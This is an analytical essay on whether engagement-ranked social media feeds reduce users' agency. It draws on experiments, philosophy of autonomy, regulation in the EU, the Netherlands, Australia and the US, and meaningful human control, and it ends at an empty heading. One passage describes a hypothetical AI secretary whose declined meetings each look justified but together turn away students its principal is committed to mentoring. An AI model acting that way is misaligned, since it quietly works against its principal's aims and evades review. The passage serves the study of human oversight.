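*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports the best evidence on whether people can stop when they want to. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones that measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

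Some participants could set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day. 89% used the feature without being paid to, and the group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which people with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

To measure habit, the researchers paid another group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day during the three weeks of payments, and six weeks later it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group. Allcott and colleagues used these results in an economic model to estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, which is about 18 waking days a year.

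Participants varied widely around the average. By the model's estimate, poor self-control accounts for less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones.

The experiment took place during the pandemic and before short videos spread to every platform, so today's figure could be higher or lower. It also measured use of whole apps and browsers, so ranking may cause some of the 48 minutes, but so may notifications, messages from friends and boredom. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with people who have a chronological feed.

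Time spent doesn't distinguish an addictive feature from an enjoyable one either. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking what people would choose in advance. A better recommender has improved the product for someone if it makes them want to set aside more time for videos, but it has worsened their self-control problem if it makes them want a stricter limit.

#### Whether this amounts to less agency

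On Frankfurt's account, the people who set limits had lost some agency because they were acting on a desire they wished were weaker, while those who were content with their use had not. Fischer and Ravizza's account implies a smaller loss, because participants in the payment group still responded to a small reason when it came at the right moment. They gave up 56 minutes a day for about $2.30.

The argument from clicks therefore partly succeeds. Many people use social media substantially more than they would choose to, but it is unknown how much of this comes from a ranking system that learns from clicks.

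### Staying because everyone else does

People may also use a platform because leaving it by themselves would be worse than staying. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much each student would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and then how the student would value a deal in which all participating students at the same university gave it up together. Some of the offers were real, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

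| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving while others are asked to leave too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

If everyone else left too, 60% of TikTok's users and 46% of Instagram's would have paid something to get rid of the platform. A company that looked only at the first row would miss this and conclude that its users valued the product highly. Of the users who would have paid, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram said they kept using the platform mainly because they feared missing out. Among students who didn't use TikTok, 83% would also have paid to switch it off on campus.

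The answers were less consistent when Bursztyn and colleagues asked directly whether people would prefer a world without the platform. Only 33% of TikTok users said yes, compared with 57% of Instagram users. Some students may want a month's break with their friends without wanting TikTok to disappear. The sample also included only college students, and campus life may make missing out especially hard for them.

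These students pass Frankfurt's test more easily than the people with self-control problems, because staying can be a considered choice when everyone else stays. Their problem is with their options, as in Raz's account, because no student alone can choose the option they want most, a campus without the app. This trap arises because other people are on the platform, so it could exist with a chronological feed, or with no AI at all.

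### Four hard cases

A librarian who picks all of someone's books need not reduce that reader's agency, because people can choose to rely on advice. The reader can still say they're tired of crime novels, ask why the librarian chose a particular book, or walk over to the shelves. Now suppose the librarian never listens and only watches which covers catch the reader's eye. A reader who asks for books to learn Spanish but glances at crime novels will get crime novels. Both librarians influence what the person reads, but the second is a greater threat to agency because the reader's considered wishes no longer affect the choice. The same would be true of a feed that chose posts this way, whether a machine or a human editor ran it.

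It is harder to judge whether people who watch videos they despise have lost agency, because they do this for different reasons. One viewer enjoys feeling contempt and sees nothing wrong with it. A journalist follows extremists for work. A third viewer feels worse each time and wishes they could stop. The system may record the same behaviour for all three and show each of them more such videos, but on Frankfurt's account only the third has lost agency. Epstein and colleagues describe how this could become a loop, in which people reply to posts that offend their values, the system learns to show them more, and they reply again. The researchers have not yet tested whether this loop exists.

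A user may be glad of a taste the feed gave them. On Frankfurt's account, this is no problem, since the user endorses the desire and its origin doesn't matter. But successful brainwashing also produces people who endorse their new desires. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines Ann, who chose a life of hard work, and Beth, whose dean secretly has her brainwashed into sharing Ann's values. Both women now endorse these values equally, but most people would say that only Ann's values are her own.

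John Christman's account handles this better. Its test is whether the person would have resisted the change if they had paid attention to how it was happening. Someone who came to love opera through recommended clips probably wouldn't object to seeing the whole history of their recommendations. A person might well object, though, if the history showed that they came to hate their neighbours because the system had learned that fear kept them watching. One weakness of the test is that the person looking back already has the new values, so it works best if people can see the history while the change is still under way.

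Finally, a system that nobody directs may steer a user. Imagine a ranking system that has learned to show a lonely man sad videos after midnight, because he watches them to the end. No engineer chose this or knows about it. If he wants to sleep and can't put the phone down, he has lost as much agency as he would have if an executive had planned it, though perhaps nobody has wronged him. Bonicalzi and colleagues draw a related distinction between the capacity for autonomy and the right to have others respect it. An experienced user who recognizes a phishing scam keeps the capacity, but the scammer has still violated the right. The lonely man may have lost the capacity without anyone deliberately violating the right.

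### How feeds can enlarge agency

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022) says the clearest advantage of recommendation over search is that it can show people things they don't know exist. The paper also distinguishes control over a feed from agency in the rest of life. A recommender that leads someone to a training course or a job can increase their agency even if they have little say over its settings. A feed with many settings may still do nothing for its user's wider aims.

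Filtering also helps because nobody can consider millions of posts. Bonicalzi and colleagues argue that people with limited time may make choices that better fit their goals when software removes what is irrelevant to them. This benefit depends on whether the software has correctly identified those goals.

Feeds can even help people find out what they want. Brown cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories and music about women who love women. The recommendations prompted her to consider the question, which she then answered herself. This fits the accounts of autonomy well, because people can hardly act on wishes they don't know they have.

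A feed can also lead people to question themselves on a false basis. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Not knowing this, she concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and cuts down contact with her family. A friend who recommended the same posts could have told her why, and she could have disagreed.

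Many users can still reflect on a feed they can't easily change. The education researcher Emily Weinstein, also quoted by the Harvard Gazette, spoke to a 17-year-old whose feed showed prom content every time she refreshed it. The girl said it didn't really change how she felt about prom, but she was tired of seeing it. Users can also ignore recommendations on purpose, as they do in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, but then they miss some content they enjoy.

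### Whether overriding clicks is paternalism

If clicks are a poor guide to what people want on reflection, a platform could give them less weight. Critics may call this paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. A person who clicks on celebrity gossip every day has chosen it, and an engineer who replaces it with economics lectures seems to claim to know better than they do.

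The objection applies to some extent to surveys as well as lectures. People may tell a researcher that they want serious news because it sounds respectable, which is why economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. Giving people what they say they want can also have unwelcome results. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but mainly because users saw fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

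However, following someone's stated wish over their click is different from overriding both. A person who sets a thirty-minute limit has decided which of their wishes should take priority, and an app that enforces the limit carries out that decision. The engineer with the economics lectures has consulted neither the person's clicks nor their wishes. Favouring clicks isn't neutral either, because it puts the person's urge to keep watching ahead of their plan to go to bed.

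Respecting a stated wish may sometimes be wrong. Stray, Halevy and colleagues ask whether a platform should refuse to show dieting videos to someone who wants them, if it can infer that the person has an eating disorder and research shows that the videos would do harm. Refusing would be paternalistic but may still be right. Such cases are a poor guide to how the whole feed should work, though. A rule that cut everyone's use by 48 minutes a day would help people who want to stop, but it would also override the wishes of the 42% who were content.

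### What premise 4 needs

The fourth premise of the popular claim is that people are parts of a machine, not agents, if a feed largely determines what they believe and do. Its defenders would have to show that users can no longer reflect on their use, change it for a reason, or choose among worthwhile alternatives. Most participants in the phone experiment could do the first two, since they set limits on themselves or cut down for a small payment. The college students did have trouble with the third, but they understood the problem and would have paid to solve it. The evidence supports the weaker premise that platforms reduce some people's agency to some degree.

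Defenders may reply that an undirected system is worse than a human editor or owner, because nobody chose its influence or can be asked to justify it. Readers who learn that a newspaper's editor is a socialist can allow for that, but a slant that differs for every user and changes from week to week is much harder to allow for.

But human direction can make things worse too. An owner can choose a political aim, pick out the people who stand in the way, and keep the plan secret. A system trained on engagement has no such plan, although it can find a person's weaknesses by trial and error. Suppose an owner and an undirected system show someone the same posts in the same order. If the person can't learn who or what chose them, both have the same effect on that person's ability to reflect, respond to reasons and leave. The lack of a director therefore reduces agency only when it makes the influence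 harder to notice, question or escape.

People choose the objectives of the large platforms' systems and can change them, so these platforms are not fully undirected. A company may not know at first that its system keeps lonely people awake, but if its staff find out and leave the objective unchanged, the effect is no longer an accident. The law can hold companies responsible without proof that they intended harm. Allcott and colleagues report that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

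## What users and governments can change

Users can try to change a company's feed with the buttons and settings it gives them. Governments can order the company to offer better ones or to change the ranking itself.

### The controls on offer

A chronological tab orders posts by time instead of by the model's predictions. Most other controls leave the ranking system running and give it more information about the user.

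| Control | What it changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological tab | The newest posts from followed accounts replace the model's selection | The list of followed accounts, which past recommendations may have shaped |
| "Not interested" button | Adds a negative reaction to the user's history | How much that reaction counts against viewing time |
| Reset | Clears the history behind the system's predictions | The objective, and the way the system learns from the next video |
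| Instagram's "Your Algorithm" | Asks for more or less of the topics on a list of the user's supposed interests | How the system chooses posts within a topic |
| "Dear Algo" and "Your Algo" on Threads, Meta's text-based app | Adds a temporary request for more or less of something | The ranking after the request expires |
| Choice of feeds on Bluesky | Hands the ranking to whoever built the chosen feed | The app that displays the posts |

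Controls that accept requests in plain language are recent. "Dear Algo" began as a joke among Threads users, who addressed public posts to the algorithm, and Meta turned it into a feature. Leech's *How to train your algorithm* describes similar tools at YouTube and X. "Dear Algo" requests are public, but "Your Algo" keeps them private and lets users set them to last from one day to one week, according to The Indian Express.

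None of these requests changes the system's objective. Someone who asks for more sport will probably get the sports posts the system predicts they will engage with.

Bluesky's users have more control, because they can switch to a feed with a different objective without leaving the network their friends use. But few could build such a feed themselves, so most depend on the judgement of whoever built it.

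### Whether the buttons work

In 2022 Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's feedback buttons with more than 20,000 volunteers. A browser extension sent YouTube a different kind of feedback for each group and none for a control group. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented only 11%.

In the most important recent test, the European Commission, which enforces EU law against the largest platforms, published preliminary findings against TikTok on 6 November 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which a user who interacts with videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, Martin (2026) reports officials as saying that refreshing the feed helps only briefly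 and that the "not interested" option stops working after a while.

The reason seems to be that TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to what users say they want, as the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* explains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system adds 1 point to a topic's score for each finished video and subtracts 10 for each press of "not interested". If a user presses it once on a dieting video, the topic's score drops from 0 to −10. If they then finish eleven more dieting videos, perhaps because they find them hard to turn off, the score rises to 1, which cancels the effect of the press.

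The Commission's investigators had TikTok's internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system designers. They keep their exact testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*.

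TikTok has run tests of its own. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which found that the company had used about 10% of its users as a control group, withholding from them a feature meant to limit repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022. The public had no way to compare users who had the feature with those who did not.

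### Feeling in control and having control

A person can feel in control of a feed without controlling it. Someone who removes celebrity gossip from a list of interests may feel satisfied even if the gossip returns a week later under another topic. People can also underestimate their control. If a button blocks half the videos they dislike, they still see the other half and may conclude that the button does nothing.

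Surveys therefore can't settle whether a control works. Matteo Fabbri, a researcher at the IMT School in Lucca, built a short-video platform to study how people use controls. His paper, *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (2026), reports how much control participants felt they had separately from how often they used each option. A researcher who builds the platform knows what every slider does, but on a commercial platform somebody has to check by comparing people whose button works with people whose button secretly does nothing, as Mozilla did. If both groups feel equally in control, that feeling doesn't show whether the button works.

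### Why so few people switch

Only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose its non-personalised feed, an EU official said, according to Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026). In the 2023 experiment on X, 24% of participants were already using the chronological feed, which X offers in a tab beside the algorithmic one. The gap is very large, though the two figures cover different kinds of users and TikTok relies much less on followed accounts.

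Many people may prefer recommendations. In an Australian survey cited by UA.News' *Australia proposes switch to turn off algorithmic recommendations on social media*, about two thirds of Generation Z respondents would keep them. But almost half of all Australians would be willing to turn them off, which is hard to reconcile with the one-in-500 figure unless something else discourages people from switching.

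Inertia is one likely obstacle, and app design is another. The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* cites analysts who said platforms had got round the EU's rules by making the option hard to find. Platforms have a commercial reason to do this, as Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has said that people use the app "a lot less" when the chronological feed is the default. This could mean that the chronological feed is worse, or that it helps people stop when they want to. Either way, the default affects behaviour far more than offering another tab does.

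### Users who click strategically

Some users try to train the ranking system through their behaviour. A person who wants more pottery videos might like every one they see, even the ones they find dull. Others try to influence what other people see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of platforms with recommendations and found that 32 had deliberately clicked or avoided clicking for this reason. Activists do this to promote posts they believe the algorithm suppresses.

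Fedorova and colleagues use game theory to work out when such campaigns succeed. Their model starts with a table of how much each user really likes each item. The platform sees only part of a second table, based on how users behave. It fills the gaps with a low-rank approximation, which keeps the strongest patterns in the data (those with the largest singular values) and discards the weak ones.

Suppose 90 readers rate a popular novel 1 and a niche novel 0, while 10 readers do the reverse. The strengths of the two patterns are √90, or about 9.5, and √10, or about 3.2. If the platform can detect only patterns stronger than 4, it misses the 10 readers' preference and shows them the popular novel too.

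Now 30 of the 90 agree to rate the niche novel 0.8. The weaker pattern rises to about 4.6, so the platform detects it and recommends the niche novel to the 10 readers who want it. The 30 helpers still get the popular novel because they rate that one higher. If they had exaggerated by rating the niche novel above 1, the platform would have treated them as fans and recommended it to them too.

The researchers also tested the strategy on real records from Goodreads, a site where people list and review books. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, then trained it again on records altered to simulate a campaign. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved considerably, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But the simulated campaign included 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books, a share few real campaigns could match.

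In the model, strategic users can correct some of a system's mistakes, but their protest also benefits a platform that wants engagement, because they click more than they otherwise would.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers any automated system that suggests information to users or determines its order. Söderlund, Engström and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating high-reach AI*, explain that its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. These platforms have to:

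- explain the main parameters of their ranking systems and let users switch easily between the available options
- offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone will like
- assess the risks that their systems create for users and society, and take reasonable steps to reduce them
- undergo independent audits
- give researchers access to data

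The EU's separate AI Act does not fill the gaps. The European Parliament wanted it to classify the ranking systems of large social platforms as high-risk AI, but the final version did not include them in that category.

Söderlund and colleagues put most weight on the rules that inform regulators and other overseers, because an individual user can't see effects that appear only across a whole population. But the quality of that information depends on the companies. Fabbri analysed audit and risk reports from Instagram, TikTok and YouTube and concluded that the platforms were aiming for minimal compliance.

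#### A Dutch court changes two apps

The clearest change to a feed so far came from a lawsuit by Bits of Freedom, a small Dutch digital-rights nonprofit. It sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned users who had chosen the chronological feed to the profiled one when they moved to another part of the app or reopened it. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that this broke the DSA. It held that making people choose repeatedly wears them down and infringes their autonomy. The court ordered Meta to make the chronological feed easy to reach and to keep it on once a user had chosen it.

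Meta said the work would take six to twelve months. According to Fabbri, it introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, though about 4% of users waited until as late as mid-March. An appeal court upheld the order on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million.

Anyone in the Netherlands can check the result by choosing the chronological feed, closing the app and opening it again. The ruling covers only Dutch users, and it doesn't affect how Meta ranks posts for people who keep the default feed. Only Meta can count how many people now use the chronological feed.

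#### The Commission's cases

The Commission has been slower. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings against TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling, which it said could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July the Commission made similar accusations against Facebook and Instagram, and wanted Meta to disable endless scrolling and autoplay (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*).

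The November case is the first to challenge an engagement-based ranking system directly. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the case rests on the duties to assess and reduce risk, so it could also affect other large platforms with similar feeds. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly.

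These demands have not yet changed the feed. TikTok can still contest the findings, and the procedure has no fixed deadline. The Commission could eventually fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. However, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the Commission would rather fix the problem than impose a penalty. Világgazdaság notes that the Commission has now accused TikTok of breaking EU rules five times without fining it once.

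Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that lasting reform requires clear, binding rules instead of small repairs. The Commission proposed one such rule in September. Its KIDS Act would forbid platforms from relying on engagement signals alone when they recommend content to minors.

If TikTok agreed to stop using viewing time, outsiders could test the promise with pairs of new accounts. Both accounts in each pair would skip most videos and press no buttons, but one would watch every video about dieting to the end. If its feed filled with dieting videos while the other's did not, viewing time would still be affecting the feed. The test would also catch a substitute, such as a signal based on how quickly people swipe to the next video.

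### Australia's choice of default

Australia went further on defaults when its parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law on 25 November 2026. The law includes a scheme called "My Feed, My Way". The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026) says that platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed contains personalised recommendations. People who decline will see posts from friends and accounts they follow. The scheme applies to users over 16 because Australia already bars younger children from many platforms.

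A default feed setting saves users from having to switch to a separate tab on every visit. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) gives the example of a football fan who has to get past a screen of recommendations to see Saturday's kickoff time. The government also wants the followed-accounts feed to be as convenient as the algorithmic one, and the user's choice to stay in place after they leave the app. But the law leaves the details to rules that the minister has yet to make. GeekRadar explains that choosing followed accounts determines whose posts appear but not necessarily their order, so a company might still rank them by predicted engagement.

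No feed has changed yet because the law takes effect after twelve months. Once it does, a company that breaches its duty of care will face a maximum fine of A$109.2 million, or 5% of its worldwide turnover if that turnover exceeds A$2.184 billion. People who suffer harm will also be able to sue, a right the Greens secured in return for their Senate votes, according to ACS's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions*.

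Anyone will be able to see whether an app keeps their chosen default, but the ranking behind it will be harder to check. The head of ACS, a professional body for Australian computing, argues that whoever checks an algorithm should be able to inspect and test it. Australia's earlier law shows why checking matters. In August, data from a parental-control app showed under-16s using Instagram and TikTok more despite the ban, according to The Straits Times' *Australia says it won’t let big tech have ‘unfettered’ access to kids*.

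### TikTok's American algorithm

The United States changed who controls TikTok's feed for American users. Officials feared that the Chinese authorities could use the app's algorithm to shape what Americans see in ways that would be hard to detect. In September 2025, President Donald Trump's administration pushed for a sale of TikTok's US business to investors including the software company Oracle. Under the terms that Fabbri quotes, the new joint venture would control the algorithm, and the venture's security partners would retrain and monitor it. The transfer took place in January 2026.

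Retraining does not necessarily change what a feed favours. A model retrained on similar data, with the same objective and the same weights on user actions, should favour broadly similar content.

To find out whether the transfer changed the feed, researchers would need to compare the feeds of similar accounts before and after it, which is possible only if somebody saved enough feeds beforehand. Even a clear difference could reflect a change in what people were posting. If the fear was that China might manipulate the feed undetected, a new owner changes whom Americans have to trust but doesn't solve the problem of detection.

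### American courts and settlements

US courts have pressured companies mainly through money. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded damages, but it did not prescribe a new design. A company that expects many similar verdicts may decide that redesigning its product is cheaper than paying damages, although outsiders could not easily tell whether the verdict prompted a later change.

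Settlements can be more specific. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve claims from US states. Business Standard's *Australia targets social media algorithms in its crackdown on Big Tech* (2026) reports that the agreement limits how long young people can scroll and stops them from switching off certain safety settings without a parent's consent. State officials could check both conditions with test accounts registered to teenagers. But Meta could meet both without changing its ranking system. European officials made a similar point about TikTok's recent settlement in Alabama, saying it "does not go as deep" into recommendations as their own case.

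### Whether state power is the greater danger

A government that can change a feed might use that power against its critics. The Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* warned that the September draft gave politicians sweeping powers over lawful speech and political debate. After the vote, opposition leader Angus Taylor called the law "a blank check for political censorship", according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*.

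Censorship could happen without a minister banning anything. Khaama Press' *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law for Tech Giants* reports that the US ambassador to Australia, David Brat, argued that vague definitions of harm, combined with very large fines, could lead companies to restrict lawful content. A company loses almost nothing by hiding a harmless post about recovering from an eating disorder, but it might be fined 5% of its turnover for recommending a harmful one. A cautious company will therefore hide some posts that the law allows.

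The communications minister, Anika Wells, replied that the law concerns "what platforms do on the internet", not what people say there. The government had also removed a clause that would have let ministers define harmful content. UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, argued that the draft was narrower than the DSA, because its duty was unlikely in practice to cover risks to democracy or elections.

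Wells's reply is convincing for the choice of default. Requiring an app to remember a person's choice gives the government no say over which posts that person sees, and the Dutch court justified its order as protecting people's freedom to gather information. The reply is weaker for the duty to prevent harm, because enforcing that duty requires deciding which content is harmful. The Commission's case against TikTok falls between the two. Ending the use of viewing time would affect videos on every subject, but the Commission chose the case because of particular subjects, and the videos it examined were legal and allowed by TikTok's rules.

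Defenders of regulation can add that unregulated feeds are also controlled, because an owner like Elon Musk can promote his own posts to millions of people overnight. Voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, but users have no vote on who owns X. This is a good reason to limit owners' power, but not to give governments the same power over what people see. The argument also assumes that voters and judges can find out what the government has done. Fabbri criticises the Commission for opening cases without adequately explaining why, and the lobby group DIGI objects that Australia's regulator will be able to use fake accounts and obtain information about people's use of online services. Fake accounts may be the best way to check whether a platform obeys the law, but users will also need a way to check how the regulator uses them.

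## How to tell meaningful human control from its absence

A company may have the right to change a feed, or a government the power to order changes, and still be unable to get the result it wants. The most developed account of what else control requires comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 the idea was a central theme of United Nations talks. Governments broadly support it but have never agreed on a definition, and the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

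The word "meaningful" is needed because a human can be present without affecting the outcome. Armed forces commonly require an operator somewhere in the "kill chain", the series of steps that leads to an attack. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that this requirement is too loose because the operator has little time, sees only part of the situation, and tends to accept whatever the machine proposes. An engineer who approves every change an AI agent recommends is in much the same position.

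### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for meaningful control. It adapts them from Fischer and Ravizza's tests of responding to reasons and owning the process, and extends those tests to the machines through which people act.

The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, so that its behaviour would be different if those reasons were different. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares this to the mercury in a thermometer, which responds to temperature but not humidity.

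A system can produce good results while tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a feed that seems to follow someone's interest in the news may be following their anger. To find out, a researcher would have to offer news that interests the person without making them angry.

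The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Responsibility can go back to an earlier decision, as it does for a drunk driver who was unable to drive well but had chosen to drink.

Tracing can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a weapon whose programmers know its limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. A platform would have the same problem if its engineers understood the ranking model but thought its social effects were the executives' responsibility, and the executives accepted that responsibility without understanding the model.

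Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, which would be impossible for a feed that makes billions of choices a day. Meaningful control also does not make a system good. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack is in control of it, and is to blame for that reason.

### Properties that someone can check

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the two conditions into four properties that engineers can design for and check:

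- **Explicit limits.** The designers state where the system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds. A platform might rule out recommending weight-loss videos to children.
- **Compatible pictures of the task.** Hiring software and an employer may mean different things by "teamwork", just as a feed and its engineers may mean different things by "interest".
- **Responsibility that matches power.** Nobody should carry more responsibility than they have authority, or more authority than they have ability. A manager who just signs off on the software's hiring recommendations has authority but may have lost the ability to judge the candidates.
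- **Links between decisions and effects.** People who make morally important decisions know that they are responsible for what follows. For any outcome, others can find the human decisions that led to it.

Meta's search agents partly satisfy the last property. Li and colleagues report that, for every proposed change, the system records the reasoning behind it, the code version, the training run, the scores and whether the agent kept it. Engineers can therefore replay the model's development step by step. Most changes, though, trace back to an agent's hypothesis rather than a human decision.

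Even a complete record can hide a bad pattern if each entry looks reasonable. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI secretary for the head of a research group. The secretary has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it disproportionately turns away students, whom the head is committed to mentoring.

Baum and colleagues recommend that people write down in advance an agent's purposes, its limits, the values it should weigh, and when it must stop and ask. They also recommend then inspecting the overall pattern of the agent's actions and revising the instructions. Wang and colleagues expect YouTube's engineers to move towards this kind of work, setting guardrails and ethical constraints while agents improve the models.

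### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the reasons to be human and relevant, but they don't say whose reasons should count. For a self-driving car, they put traffic law ahead of a driver's interpretation of it. Feeds have no such agreed ranking. An owner may want revenue or political influence, and engineers may want a system they can defend to their colleagues. A user may want entertainment now and sleep later. The public includes people who never open the app but live with its effects on politics. Stray and colleagues point out that a recommender has to be useful to its operator by some measure, so the owner's reasons will always have some influence.

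A feed can follow its owner's reasons perfectly and ignore everyone else's. Suppose an owner wants videos about a football club to get 20% more views, and they do. A week later he changes his mind, and the views fall back. Throughout, engineers object, users press "not interested" and politicians complain, all without effect. If only the owner's reasons are relevant, this feed meets the tracking condition, even though its users have no more say than they would if nobody controlled it.

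Showing that a feed reliably follows some human's reasons is enough to refute the claim that AI runs it. Users and the public have grounds to ask for more, because the feed uses people's time and attention and some of its harms fall on people who never agreed to them. Friends can also keep one another on a platform, as happened with many of the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok together. In such cases, an owner has a weak defense in saying that anyone who dislikes the feed can leave.

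Giving users a formal say may not be enough either. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) reports an argument by Pozzi and Santoni de Sio that participation falls short of meaningful control if a system accepts only the preferences its model can recognise. For example, a settings page that lists topics lets a user ask for less football, but not for fewer videos that start family arguments or for the feed to stop at eleven.

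One user's reasons can also conflict with each other. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses a proposal to sort reasons by how close they are to the action. The wish to see another video is close, while the plan to get enough sleep is more distant. Under one suggested rule, a system follows a close reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one. For example, a self-driving car would let its passenger take the wheel, but take back control if she failed to slow down for an obstruction. A feed that followed this rule would stop at the bedtime its user had set.

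Kozlovski objects that reasons often don't settle a choice. Someone deciding between careers in law and as a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they aren't equally good. A person with a free hour may face the same problem choosing between legal history and clarinet music. The feed can't follow the balance of reasons when it favours neither option, so somebody has to choose. If the system decides by predicted viewing time, the company has made that choice for the user.

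### Eight tests

The table lists predictions that follow from these ideas. Much of the data has to exist before a change goes live, because people can easily convince themselves afterwards that they intended the result.

| Test | If people have control | If they lack it | Data needed | Today's platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deliberate change has the intended effect | Most changes move the outcome in the intended direction | Outcomes move unpredictably or drift back | Aims written down before launch; long-running comparison groups | Partly: Twitter's engineers reportedly boosted Musk's posts within a day, but a campaign against late-night viewing increased it |
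| Staff can forecast effects before launch | Forecasts beat simple guessing | Forecasts do no better than guessing | Dated forecasts and later results | Doubtful: only about 5% of the ideas that Kuaishou's engineers develop reach launch |
| The company changes the system for good reasons, even if engagement falls | Some well-founded changes survive the loss | The company rejects or reverses all of them | Records of launch decisions, including rejections | Sometimes: Facebook expected its 2018 change to reduce time spent, but Zuckerberg limited what later fixes could cost |
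| A named person understands the system and answers for it | One person can explain its likely effects and accepts responsibility for them | Each department points to another | Names, interviews and decision records | Not shown: memos trace some Facebook decisions to Zuckerberg, but a former employee said the company didn't understand how they might backfire |
| People can stop it or roll it back at a bearable cost | Engineers restore an earlier version quickly and the business survives | Nobody can restore it, or the loss would ruin the company | Practice rollbacks and their costs | Yes for single changes: Facebook turned emergency measures off and later back on |
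| People set and understand the objective | Staff can say which of two posts it favours, and why | Staff know only that a metric rose | The objective itself; a quiz for staff | Partly: people set the top-level goals, but agents write rewards at YouTube |
| Outsiders can verify all this | Independent testers reach the same results as the company | The public has only the company's word | Access to the live system, test accounts and records | Mostly no: X has published its weights but not its full model or real training data |
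| Users endorse the result on reflection | Most informed users want to keep the feed | Many want it changed but can't change it | Surveys that explain the feed; real choices between feeds | Mixed: Twitter users slightly preferred ranked tweets overall but rated the political ones lower |

An owner who ignored users and the public could still pass most of these tests, but would probably fail those for outside verification and users' endorsement.

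#### Scoring forecasts

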